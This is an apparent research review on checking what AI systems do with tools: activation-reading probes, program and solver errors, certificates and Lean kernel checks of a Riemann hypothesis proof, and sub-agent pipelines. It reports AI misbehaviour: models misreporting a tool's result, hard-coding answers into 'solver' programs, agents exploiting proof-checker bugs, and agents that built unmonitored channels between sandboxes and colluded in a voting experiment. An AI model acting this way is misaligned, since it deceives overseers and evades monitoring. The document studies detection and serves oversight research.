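| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

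None of the tools improved the predictions, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. The tools also did not help when Qwen3-8B was the target model. Changing the number of readings or tokens made no meaningful difference, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 searched for better prompts and settings for each tool.

### Why the readings did not help

The predictors did use the readings. In the `randomNum` case, the NLA described Gemma as probably generating a number "between min and max", which helped the predictor recognise that the names were the problem. Other readings misled the predictors, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

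One of the misleading readings involved a tool call. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which appeared only once in the prompt, as the default value for a different tool. When the investigator changed that default, Gemma stopped using "xqc". But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers. From the transcript alone, the predictor had correctly judged it more likely than not that changing the default would matter, with a probability of 0.56. After reading the descriptions, it lowered that probability to 0.32.

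Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools usually describe both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. They checked the NLA's output for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, and found the link explicitly stated for only three (0.6%). Looser clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the transcript already showed. Adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by 0.001.

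The readings also made the predictor more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The predictor may have treated the lack of an explicit cause as evidence that there was none.

The same tools have done better in tests where researchers secretly trained a model to have an unusual behaviour. For example, a secret word can stand out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The causes in CHIVE were usually in the prompt already, so the activations had less to add. The 491 episode is more like the secret word, because the model's activations contained its answer before that number appeared anywhere in the text. Someone reading the transcript could only have guessed that it was there. This suggests that reading the activations is most useful before the tool returns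 its result, or when the model's own answer differs from that result.

### How far the result extends

CHIVE did not specifically test how models use tools. About 91% of its main pool of prompts came from ordinary chatbot conversations, and the rest involved tools or developer instructions. Every prompt ended with a user's message, so the test hardly covered what a model does with a result that has just come back. The target models also answered without extended reasoning and in at most 500 tokens.

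A blog post, also titled *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), gives further reasons for caution. The behaviours studied were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations. Investigators also often want to know what a model believed, but CHIVE tested only whether an edit would change its behaviour.

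But claims about what a model believed often imply claims about what caused its behavior. For example, a model's belief that a forbidden shortcut was legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have refused to take the shortcut without that belief. The researchers therefore recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also point out that most case studies in system cards don't compare their findings with those of someone who has only read the transcript.

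CHIVE tested only tools that read activations. It excluded methods that change them, because using them could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. It did not test attribution graphs either, so the negative result does not directly undermine the explanation of the 491 episode.

A description from an NLA can also become the basis for an intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit the description from z to z′, rebuild an activation from each version and calculate the difference

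Δ = R(z′) − R(z).

The researchers then add a scaled Δ to the running model's activations. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions offered a reward for even numbers, and the model almost always chose an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector, the model chose odd numbers more often, an effect stronger than a random vector's. In a similar test of the 491 episode, they could edit the model's own answer in the description of the question and see whether the reported number changed.

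Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the explanation for that episode could be found without activations. They described the false report, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, two older models whose training data predated the NLA paper, and asked for five hypotheses. In all ten attempts, the first hypothesis was that Opus 4.6 had computed the answer itself and relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

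The explanation is easier to guess than to confirm. Deception was also plausible, and the attribution graph gave evidence for choosing between the two. Researchers could run a further test without access to activations by keeping the instructions and the rigged tool but replacing the sum with one that the model cannot do alone. If the false reports came from the model's own answers, they should become much rarer. If the model still replaced the tool's number with another, an earlier computation would not explain those cases.

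## Can the program be read, or its result checked, instead?

Someone who doubts that 48,217 × 90,653 is 4,371,015,701 can read the line of Python that produced the number, run it again or check the product another way, without examining the model's activations. For many results that a model delegates to a tool, this evidence is stronger than anything a probe could offer, but it covers some parts of the path from question to answer much better than others.

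### From question to final answer

In the notation of Payoungkhamdee and colleagues, the interpreter runs a program c and produces an output o that depends only on c. In practice it also depends on the environment e, which includes the interpreter's version, the installed libraries, any files the program reads and the clock:

o = run(c, e).

If the program is deterministic, anyone who has c and e can reproduce o exactly. For this reason, researchers called program-aided reasoning faithful, meaning that the stated reasoning is the process that produced the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 was not faithful, because the model described the schoolbook method but had used another. This mismatch can't arise with a program, because the interpreter runs the program itself. Qiao and colleagues also described programs as more robust and interpretable.

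This kind of faithfulness applies to only one of the four links between the question and the final answer.

| Link | What can go wrong | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Question to program | The program solves a different problem or contains an answer chosen beforehand | Reading the program; testing it on cases with known answers |
| Program to output | A library, file or time limit changes the output | A log of versions and inputs; a second run |
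| Output to return | The scaffold shortens or alters the output | Comparing the execution log with the transcript |
| Return to final answer | The model ignores or misreports the return | Comparing the two texts; altering the return |

The model's forward passes produce only the first and last links. Ordinary software produces the middle two, and if the developer keeps ordinary records, those are enough to check them.

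### Programs that solve the wrong problem

A correct solver gives a wrong answer if the model describes the problem to it incorrectly. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling bus drivers and choosing sites for warehouses. For each problem, a model wrote a reusable program, which the researchers ran on many sets of input data, for 4,577 instances in total.

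The models wrote programs in three ways. In the first, they used plain Python and had to design the search for a solution themselves. In the second, they used Python to specify the variables and constraints for OR-Tools, an existing solver, which did the search. In the third, they wrote the variables and constraints in MiniZinc, a language made for stating such problems, and the same solver did the search. A separate verifier checked whether each returned solution met the constraints and, where the problem asked for the best solution, whether it was optimal.

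The table shows the share of returned solutions that failed this check.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 39.1% | 18.8% | 14.4% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 16.1% | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 11.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |

All these solutions arrived on time and in the right format, so a user without a verifier would have had no sign that they were wrong. In plain Python, the error may be in the search or in the description of the problem. With OR-Tools, the solver does the search, so most of the wrong solutions probably come from errors in the description. Newer models may make fewer such errors.

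Among returned solutions, MiniZinc programs had the lowest error rates, but they returned solutions less often. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 52.2% of all instances correctly with MiniZinc and 70.2% with Python and OR-Tools. An error rate that leaves out instances with no returned solution can therefore make a method look better than it is.

Asking for speed made some programs less reliable. When Wang and colleagues told the models to make their programs efficient, the median speed-up was only 1.03 to 1.12 times. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with OR-Tools, the share of wrong solutions rose from 16.1% to 32.2%. One cause was that models added unproven limits on the solution. If such a limit excludes the true optimum, the solver will return a worse solution even when it searches the remaining possibilities perfectly.

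*StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), a study of models that translate mathematics into the formal language Lean, separates two kinds of mistake. A model may misunderstand the question, for example by leaving out the constant in an indefinite integral, or it may understand the question but translate it badly, for example by turning "if and only if" into a statement that covers only one direction. Running the program again would not reveal either kind of mistake, but a reader who knows both the question and Lean can catch them by reading the program.

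### When the program's text doesn't settle the output

Even when a program describes the right problem, its text may not fully determine its output. Wang and colleagues noticed that models often gave the solver a time limit that nobody had asked for. The same program may then find the best solution on a fast computer but stop too early on a slow one.

The models also wrapped their calls to OR-Tools in code that handed difficult instances to a simpler search written in plain Python. A reader who saw the solver's name in the program might assume it had produced an answer that came from the backup search. The researchers banned both practices in their prompts to keep the comparison fair. Outside such an experiment, an execution log needs to record the final output, which part of the program ran, and whether the solver finished.

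### Answers fixed before the program runs

A program can also look like a calculation while containing an answer that the model has already worked out. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, illustrate the possibilities with a seating puzzle. Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3, Ann is to the left of Bob, and Cy is not in chair 1. A program that solves the puzzle could look like this:

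```
from itertools import permutations
for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

It prints `1 2 3`. So does this one:

```
print(1, 2, 3)
```

Both outputs follow from their programs, and both are correct. But the second program checks nothing, so its answer is only as reliable as the reasoning the model did before writing the program.

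In intermediate cases, a program may search for Bob's and Cy's chairs but take Ann's from the model's reasoning, or it may search properly but try the arrangements in an order that reaches the model's preferred answer first. If the list in the first program were `[1, 3, 2]`, it would print `1 3 2`, the puzzle's other solution. Choosing the order this way is usually harmless, because the program still tests every constraint.

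The researchers collected 2,000 programs, with the reasoning that preceded them, from three open models. The tasks were scheduling meetings, planning itineraries, solving logic puzzles and rearranging blocks. The models were prompted to leave the solving to the program, but their reasoning included attempts to solve the problem in 85% of cases and a complete answer in 77%. Most programs then computed the answer from scratch. Of the 1,791 that ran, 163 (about 9%) took something from the earlier answer, including 47 that just printed it. Forty of those 47 came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, writing Python for one kind of task.

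Language models did most of the labelling. They agreed with human labels on 94% of paragraphs of reasoning and, in a separate check, on 38 of 40 programs. The human in the separate check could see the evidence the judging model had used, so the second figure may be somewhat too high.

How a program used the earlier answer made a large difference when that answer was wrong.

| How the program used the model's earlier answer | Correct when that answer was wrong |
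|---|---|
| Printed it | 0 of 19 |
| Took some of its decisions | 1 of 13 |
| Searched in an order that favoured it | 2 of 2 |
| Computed the answer independently | about 27 of 84 |

When the earlier answer was right, the programs that only printed it passed every test, so checking only the outputs can't detect them. Reading the code can reveal them, at least in the simplest cases. Programs that hard-code part of an answer, or search in an order that favours it, are harder to spot without the model's reasoning. Amonkar and colleagues left out Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini because their developers provide at most a summary of that reasoning.

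In 37 of the 84 independent cases, the program printed the same wrong answer as the model's reasoning, although the program had apparently taken nothing from that reasoning. The model may have misread a constraint and used the same misreading in both. Agreement between a model's own answer and its program's output is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately, which limits how much a tool call can add as confirmation.

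Telling the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter, and some models switched from printing an itinerary to hard-coding the order of its stops. Replacing the values in the problem with placeholders, and giving the program the real values only when it ran, reduced the behaviour by 97% without reducing accuracy.

Hiding the data from the model also provides evidence about where the answer was computed. If the values were not in the context before the program ran, the model's activations at that point could not have contained an answer that depended on them. The method works only if a developer can separate a problem's structure from its data, which is easy for a timetable but difficult for a question in ordinary prose.

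### Could a probe detect faulty code?

Activations might still help check whether the program fits the question, since the model writes the code in its own forward passes. Researchers could train a probe to predict whether code is correct from activations at the end of each program, using test results as labels. Two findings suggest there would be some signal. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan could often read the correct digit from a model's activations when it was about to write a wrong one. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy by using the model's confidence in its code, measured from token probabilities alone, to decide whether it should trust the result.

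Such a probe should work better when the model interprets the question correctly but writes faulty code than when it misinterprets the question. In the first case, the model's activations may contain both the intended meaning and the faulty code, and a probe could detect the difference. In the second, the code matches what the model represents, so there may be no mismatch to detect. If the programs are labeled using weak tests, the probe would learn to predict which programs pass those tests rather than which are correct.

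The rarity of errors also limits how useful a warning is. Suppose 10.7% of a model's solutions are wrong, as with GPT-5.3-Codex and OR-Tools, and a probe flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it would flag 86 of the 107 wrong ones and 179 of the 893 correct ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be right. Of the 735 solutions it didn't flag, only 21 would be wrong, or about 3%. A developer could use this probe to decide which programs to examine first, but not to approve the rest.

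### Checking the result instead of the program

Some results can be checked without reading the program at all. A certificate is extra output that lets anyone confirm a result without repeating the search for it. A linear program, in which both the goal and the constraints are sums of multiples of the variables, gives a simple example:

maximise x + y

subject to x + 2y ≤ 4, 3x + y ≤ 6, and x, y ≥ 0.

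A solver returns the maximum, 2.8, at the point x = 1.6, y = 1.2. This point satisfies both constraints, since 1.6 + 2.4 = 4 and 4.8 + 1.2 = 6, so a total of 2.8 is possible. We still have to show that no other point does better.

For this purpose, the solver also returns two multipliers, 0.4 for the first constraint and 0.2 for the second. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers gives

0.4x + 0.8y ≤ 1.6

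0.6x + 0.2y ≤ 1.2.

Adding the two lines gives

x + y ≤ 2.8.

Every point that satisfies the constraints must satisfy their sum, so no allowed point has a total above 2.8. The proof takes a few multiplications, and it holds no matter where the multipliers came from, even if the solver had a bug or a person guessed them.

The same method works for linear programs of any size. If the problem is to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, a certificate is a list of multipliers u ≥ 0 for which every entry of Aᵀu is at least as large as the matching entry of c. Then, for every allowed x,

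c·x ≤ (Aᵀu)·x = u·(Ax) ≤ u·b.

When u·b equals the value the solver found, that value is the maximum. Checking u takes one pass through the numbers in the problem, even when finding it takes a long search.

The certificate is a proof about this linear program and doesn't show whether it was the right one to solve. Suppose x and y are numbers of delivery vans. The model should then have specified that both must be whole numbers, since nobody can buy 1.6 vans. Rounding the solution to two vans and one van breaks the second constraint, because 3 × 2 + 1 = 7. The true maximum is 2, for example with one van of each kind. The original multipliers still help, since a whole number that is at most 2.8 is at most 2, but someone first has to notice that the question requires whole numbers.

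Problems without an optimum often have certificates too. Multiplying a claimed pair of factors shows whether they give the original number, and going through the constraints shows whether a timetable meets them. Certifying that no timetable exists is usually harder, because a failed search doesn't rule one out unless the solver also supplies a proof that it covered every possibility.

### A proof of 17 million lines

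The largest recent example of a certificate is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

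The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a statement is a type, in roughly the sense in which "whole number" is a type in other programming languages, and a proof is an object of that type. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the object really has the type it should. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

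```
theorem small_sum : 36 + 59 = 95 := rfl
```

The text before `:=` is the statement. The proof is `rfl`, which means that both sides evaluate to the same value, and the kernel confirms this by calculating. If someone changed 95 to 96, the kernel would reject the proof. Longer proofs combine smaller ones. For example, a proof of A and a proof that A implies B together make a proof of B, and the kernel checks each such step.

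The kernel's check doesn't depend on who wrote a proof or why. Even if Claude's activations had contained features for deception while it wrote one of the lemmas, the theorem would still be true, because the kernel would have accepted the lemma only if it followed. An absence of suspicious features would also be no reason to accept a lemma that the kernel rejected. Activations could help answer other questions, such as how Claude came up with the central ideas.

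### How mathematicians checked the proof

The day after the release, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog. They gave four reasons. The statement of the hypothesis is part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the files without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers had accepted the proof.

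Comparing the statements guards against a trick that would be hard to spot in 17 million lines. A library could define an easier proposition, name it after the Riemann hypothesis and prove that instead. The community therefore put the real statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib and used the tools to compare it with the library's version. The community also ran the proof checkers on an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the check.

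*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, and Lean's kernel accepted every one when the researchers replayed them. A second kernel, nanoda, written independently in another programming language, accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas on which the main theorems depend. The scripts are public, and other people have repeated the work on their own machines. This matters because Rubinstein ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which might seem circular.

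On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, also produced with Claude. Rubinstein checked this version too, and it passed six kernels in a five-hour run.

People still have to check the assumptions behind a proof, because anyone can prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean by declaring it an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and for both versions of the proof, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms. These state that two propositions that imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any nonempty collection, and that elements a construction treats as equivalent become equal in the result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the files declared no new axioms and that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical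 to the official one.

### The lines that people have to read

No checker can determine whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It looks right, though, and Lean accepts it as well-formed. Nobody could prove it, which would at least reveal the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds.

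Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short. In words, if the Riemann zeta function is zero at some complex number, that number has a real part of ½, unless it is 1 or a negative even number. The function's zeros are closely connected with the primes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what would happen without each condition. The zeta function is zero at the negative even numbers, so the statement would be false if it didn't exclude them.

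The formal hypothesis excludes 1. In ordinary mathematics, ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that brought the zeta function and the formal hypothesis into Mathlib. The project's construction happens to give ζ(1) a value of about −0.977. Loeffler's first announced version of the hypothesis did not exclude 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out the risk. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. Because the value is not 0, excluding 1 makes no difference, and Lean can prove that as well.

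Alpöge's release also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Its three statements about these functions were new, so they had received less scrutiny than the one in Mathlib. Two of them apply only where the real part of s is strictly greater than 0. If they also covered 0, they would be false, because some of these functions have zeros where the real part is 0. Altogether, Artificial Wasteland counts 24 lines that a person needs to read, including the list of axioms.

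The words in those lines get their meaning from definitions elsewhere. The original proof and the shorter one use different versions of Mathlib. Sutherland found that the two versions had the same top-level definitions but differed in some lower-level ones, and nobody had formally proved the versions equivalent. This is a small worry for the Riemann hypothesis, since many people use and inspect Mathlib, but it can be a bigger one where the definitions are new.

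The company Axiom's 2026 formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI. When the Xena post was written, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The author thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it. The post also examines 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could easily have assumed so.

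### Can the kernel be trusted?

All of this relies on the kernel being correct, and in July 2026 it had a bug. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple sequence of numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

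A week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past the main kernel, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that also fails to start. De Moura was more favourable, because the false proof needed a different bug in each checker and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. The episode gives some support to both views, since two checkers are better than one but both can accept the same false proof, especially if an AI system is searching for a combination of bugs that lets one through.

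The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive and recommends the strictest checks for them. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

Breitner responded by building a checker that comes with its own proof. Claude wrote the program, called con-leche, and a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, which means that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. The official Lean kernel checked Claude's proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that errors could still enter through the software that turns con-leche into a running program. A second version in Rust, called con-ron, reduces this risk because the same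 error is unlikely to occur in both languages. Both versions were among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

Several kernels with different code have now checked the Lean files, and two of those kernels have themselves been proved correct. People can therefore be confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding why. Rubinstein is still writing a readable guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second draft, at 265 pages, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves in full.

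### Results that have no certificate

Many tasks people give AI agents have no equivalent of the multipliers or the kernel. Suppose a model writes a program that estimates a 70% chance that a company will miss its sales target. Anyone can rerun the program and confirm that it outputs 70%. But the company's actual sales won't settle whether 70% was a reasonable estimate, since either outcome can follow a good forecast or a bad one. Checking the method takes many forecasts. If it is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events it rates at 70% should happen. Even a good record only covers past forecasts, and the next one may rest on a bad assumption.

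Simulations allow more checks. If a model writes a program to simulate the flow of air over a wing, an engineer can repeat the run with a finer grid, test the program on a simpler shape whose solution is known, and confirm that the total mass of air stays the same. These tests catch programming and rounding errors. The engineer would need a wind tunnel to test whether the equations suit the real wing. The equations came from the model's forward passes, so its activations might contain evidence of other candidate equations, but they could not show which were right.

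When an agent searches the literature and returns a list of papers, a person can open each one and check that it exists and supports the claim. If the agent reports that nobody has studied a question, there are no papers to check. The log may contain every query the agent sent and every title that came back, which would let a reader judge how thorough the search was. But neither the log nor the model's activations would reveal a relevant paper that the search missed because the paper used different terms or the search engine did not index it.

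## What changes when the tool is another model?

An AI agent that needs to search the literature may give the job to a second language model, which reads the papers and sends back a summary. Engineers often call the first model the orchestrator and the second a sub-agent. Unlike a Python interpreter, a sub-agent produces activations, but in a separate run from the orchestrator's and often in a different network on another company's computers.

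### Who can read the sub-agent's activations?

The easiest sub-agent to study is a copy of the orchestrator. *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?* (Żywot, Chen and de Rijke, 2026) describes a system that loaded one model and switched it between planning, searching and coding by changing its instructions. Whoever runs such a system can record the activations in every role. Because the weights are the same, researchers can also apply a probe trained on the orchestrator to the sub-agent, or patch activations from one role's run into the other's. The probe may lose accuracy, though, since the sub-agent works from different instructions. The probes that predicted whether a model needed a tool, for example, did noticeably worse on question sets unlike their training data.

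If the sub-agent is a different model with open weights, the developer can still record everything but usually has to train new probes. A thought experiment shows why. Suppose we rotate every activation vector h in a network's residual stream by a matrix Q and adjust the weights to match. Setting aside some details of how layers rescale their inputs, the new network gives the same outputs as the old one. A probe with weights w used to compute w·h. On the new network it computes w·(Qh), which is generally a different number. The correct probe is now Qw, because

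(Qw)·(Qh) = w·h.

Even two networks that behave identically can need different probes. The internal representations of separately trained networks differ by more than a rotation, and their residual streams often have different numbers of dimensions. Gong and colleagues used the same procedure on all their models but fitted a new tool-call vector to each.

When the other model runs on a remote service, only the provider can record its activations or run probes on them. The caller gets the reply and anything else the provider chooses to send, such as a summary of the model's reasoning.

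| Sub-agent | Who can record its activations | Do the orchestrator's probes work on it? | Can the caller repeat a call exactly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the orchestrator | Whoever runs the system | Yes, but their accuracy in the new role needs testing | Nearly, if the software saved the full context and the random choices |
| Different model with open weights | Whoever runs the system | Usually not; researchers have to train new ones | Nearly, under the same conditions |
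| Model behind a remote service | The provider | No, and the caller cannot train new ones | Not reliably, since the provider may change the model or its settings |

### What the text leaves out

In all three cases, normally only text passes between the models. Suppose a search agent has to find a catalogue number. In one run it gives 55% probability to the number it writes and 45% to another, and in a second run it gives 99% to the same number. If the two replies are identical, the orchestrator's activations will be identical too. Let B be the sub-agent's activations, r its reply, c the rest of the orchestrator's context and A the orchestrator's activations. Since c and r determine A,

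P(B | A, c, r) = P(B | c, r).

The orchestrator receives only the sub-agent's text, so its activations reveal nothing about the sub-agent's confidence or reasons beyond what that text reveals. If the text is a nine-digit number, it carries at most 30 bits of information, although the sub-agent computed thousands of numbers per token in every layer.

Often the orchestrator doesn't receive the full reply. In a later system that Żywot and colleagues tested, software wrote a new prompt for the orchestrator at every turn. The prompt contained the question, the initial plan and, for each completed step, the name of the tool, its goal and a brief summary of the result. Such summaries keep the prompt short but can omit a doubt that the search agent expressed. When the researchers removed this structured memory, accuracy fell from 55.0% to 36.7% on AIME problems but rose from 14.0% to 18.0% on questions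 that require several linked searches.

A developer can ask the sub-agent to write down its confidence and its reasons. The sub-agent generates these as more text, and they may be wrong, as was Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it had added 36 and 59.

Another option is to repeat the call and see whether the reply changes. If a search agent finds the right number 80% of the time and its errors are independent, three calls will all be right only 51% of the time, but at least two will be right about 90% of the time. Disagreement between the replies is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because all three calls may rely on the same faulty web page.

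### A wrong identifier and a correct calculation

Żywot and colleagues document an error that passed through a system of this kind, in which the orchestrator and its sub-agents all ran on Qwen3-8B. To answer a question, the system had to look up an identifier and calculate something from it. The search agent returned the wrong identifier, although Qwen3-8B had learned the correct one in training. The code agent used the wrong identifier in its calculation, and the final answer was wrong.

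An invented example shows how little such an error stands out. Suppose the task is to find the check digit that a nine-digit catalogue number would have under the rule for ten-digit ISBNs. The rule multiplies the digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, adds the results to get S, and takes

check digit = (11 − S mod 11) mod 11.

For the number 204518736, S is 182 and the check digit is 5. If the search agent swaps the last two digits and returns 204518763, S is 185 and the check digit is 2. The code agent has applied the right rule and done the arithmetic correctly, so a reviewer who examined only its work would approve it.

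The search agent's work may also look sound. Either the agent accurately copied a wrong number from a web page, or it misread a page that had the right one. A log of the retrieved pages would distinguish these cases, because software can check whether the returned number appears in them.

Reading activations might have helped most in the orchestrator. The model knew the correct identifier, so a probe could perhaps have found it before the search began, and a mismatch with the returned value would then have been a warning. This would resemble the case of the rigged tool that returned 492, except that there the model kept its own answer. Żywot and colleagues did not read activations. They attribute the error to the model's excessive trust in tools, which fits the MemToC experiments, where models of similar size usually repeated a tool's wrong result.

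Making the orchestrator distrust its search agent would probably do more harm than good. Without web search, the system's accuracy on the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, fell from 23.0% to 13.3%. A more targeted remedy is to let ordinary software do the lookup. In an article on agents in biology, Anthropic describes a case study in which several AI agents had to retrieve genetic sequences from a virus database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough. When the researchers added a program that always retrieves the same records for the same request, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The agent still has to request the right record, but the program finds and copies the data.

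### Does explaining each part explain the failure?

*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that explaining one component's action does not explain why a whole run failed. In its hypothetical example, an observer has a map of the pixels that mattered to the image-processing component, attention weights from the reasoning component, and logs from the tool-running component. These explanations have no common unit, so the observer cannot compare them to find which component was at fault.

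Errors can also cause failures several steps later. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a mistake in perception at step t restricts the reasoning at step t + 2, affects the choice of tool at t + 4 and causes a visible failure at t + 7. A correct explanation of the last step would not reveal the original mistake. And if a system serves many users at once, engineers may have thousands of explanations and no easy way to tell which request failed or whether requests interfered with each other. Zhu and colleagues argue that the field needs new methods that trace causes through whole runs, but they do not test this experimentally.

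The wrong identifier supports their main point, since even a perfect explanation of the code agent would miss the cause. But a complete log would help a lot in finding it, because sub-agents affect one another only through messages and shared files or memory, and software can record all of these. An engineer who knows the correct identifier can search the log for the first place where a different one appears, even though the log doesn't show the sub-agent's reasons for writing it.

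Rerunning single steps can then test the suspected cause. The engineer corrects the output of step i, lets the system continue from there and measures

Eᵢ = P(right answer | step i corrected) − P(right answer | step i unchanged).

This extends the counterfactual test on what a tool returns to every step of a run. It also gives a common unit for components that process images, search the web or write code, which partly answers the objection about incompatible explanations.

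The method has limits that favour Zhu and colleagues' position. If a run contains both a wrong identifier and a wrong formula, correcting either one alone leaves the answer wrong, so neither step seems to have an effect. With 15 steps and 20 reruns for each test, testing the steps one at a time takes 300 partial runs, and testing every pair takes another 2,100. For many steps, nobody knows what the correct output would have been.

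Zhu and colleagues are also sceptical of methods that measure a component's contribution by leaving it out, because a system without perception, for example, fails entirely. Leaving out some other components can be informative. When Żywot and colleagues removed the code agent, accuracy on 60 AIME problems rose slightly, from 55.0% to 60.0%. But these averages don't explain any particular failure.

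Logs and reruns therefore seem the best place to start when an error passes from agent to agent as text, provided the logs exist. Zhu and colleagues say that few deployed systems keep detailed records of reasoning, intermediate states or messages between agents. They also sensibly propose testing whether any new method helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures better than existing methods do. Engineers could run that test on systems with planted faults, with logs and reruns together as the obvious baseline.

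### Reading a whole committee at once

Logs are less useful when agents hide what they are doing. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing exploited a flaw in a package manager. The agents built unmonitored channels between their sandboxes and used them to coordinate attacks on third parties. Agents can also hide signals in messages that look innocent. The paper therefore tests whether activations from several agents, taken together, reveal collusion.

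In the main experiment, a committee of four agents voted between two options. The researchers ran each of 50 scenarios, from 17 fields including medicine, finance and law, both with an honest committee and with one that contained colluders. The colluders first agreed in a private channel to steer the vote toward an assigned, worse option, then joined the open discussion and concealed their plan. The researchers repeated the experiment with four open-weight models.

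For each model, they trained a linear probe to separate colluding agents from honest ones. If zⱼ is agent j's activation vector and d the direction the probe learned, the agent's score is

sⱼ = zⱼ · d.

They then combined the scores in several ways. One method takes the highest score. Another, designed for two colluders among four agents, puts the scores in descending order and computes

½(s₁ + s₂) − ½(s₃ + s₄).

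For scores of 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the result is 1.9. A third method does not use the probe and instead measures how similar the agents' activation vectors are. That comparison makes sense only when all the agents run on the same network.

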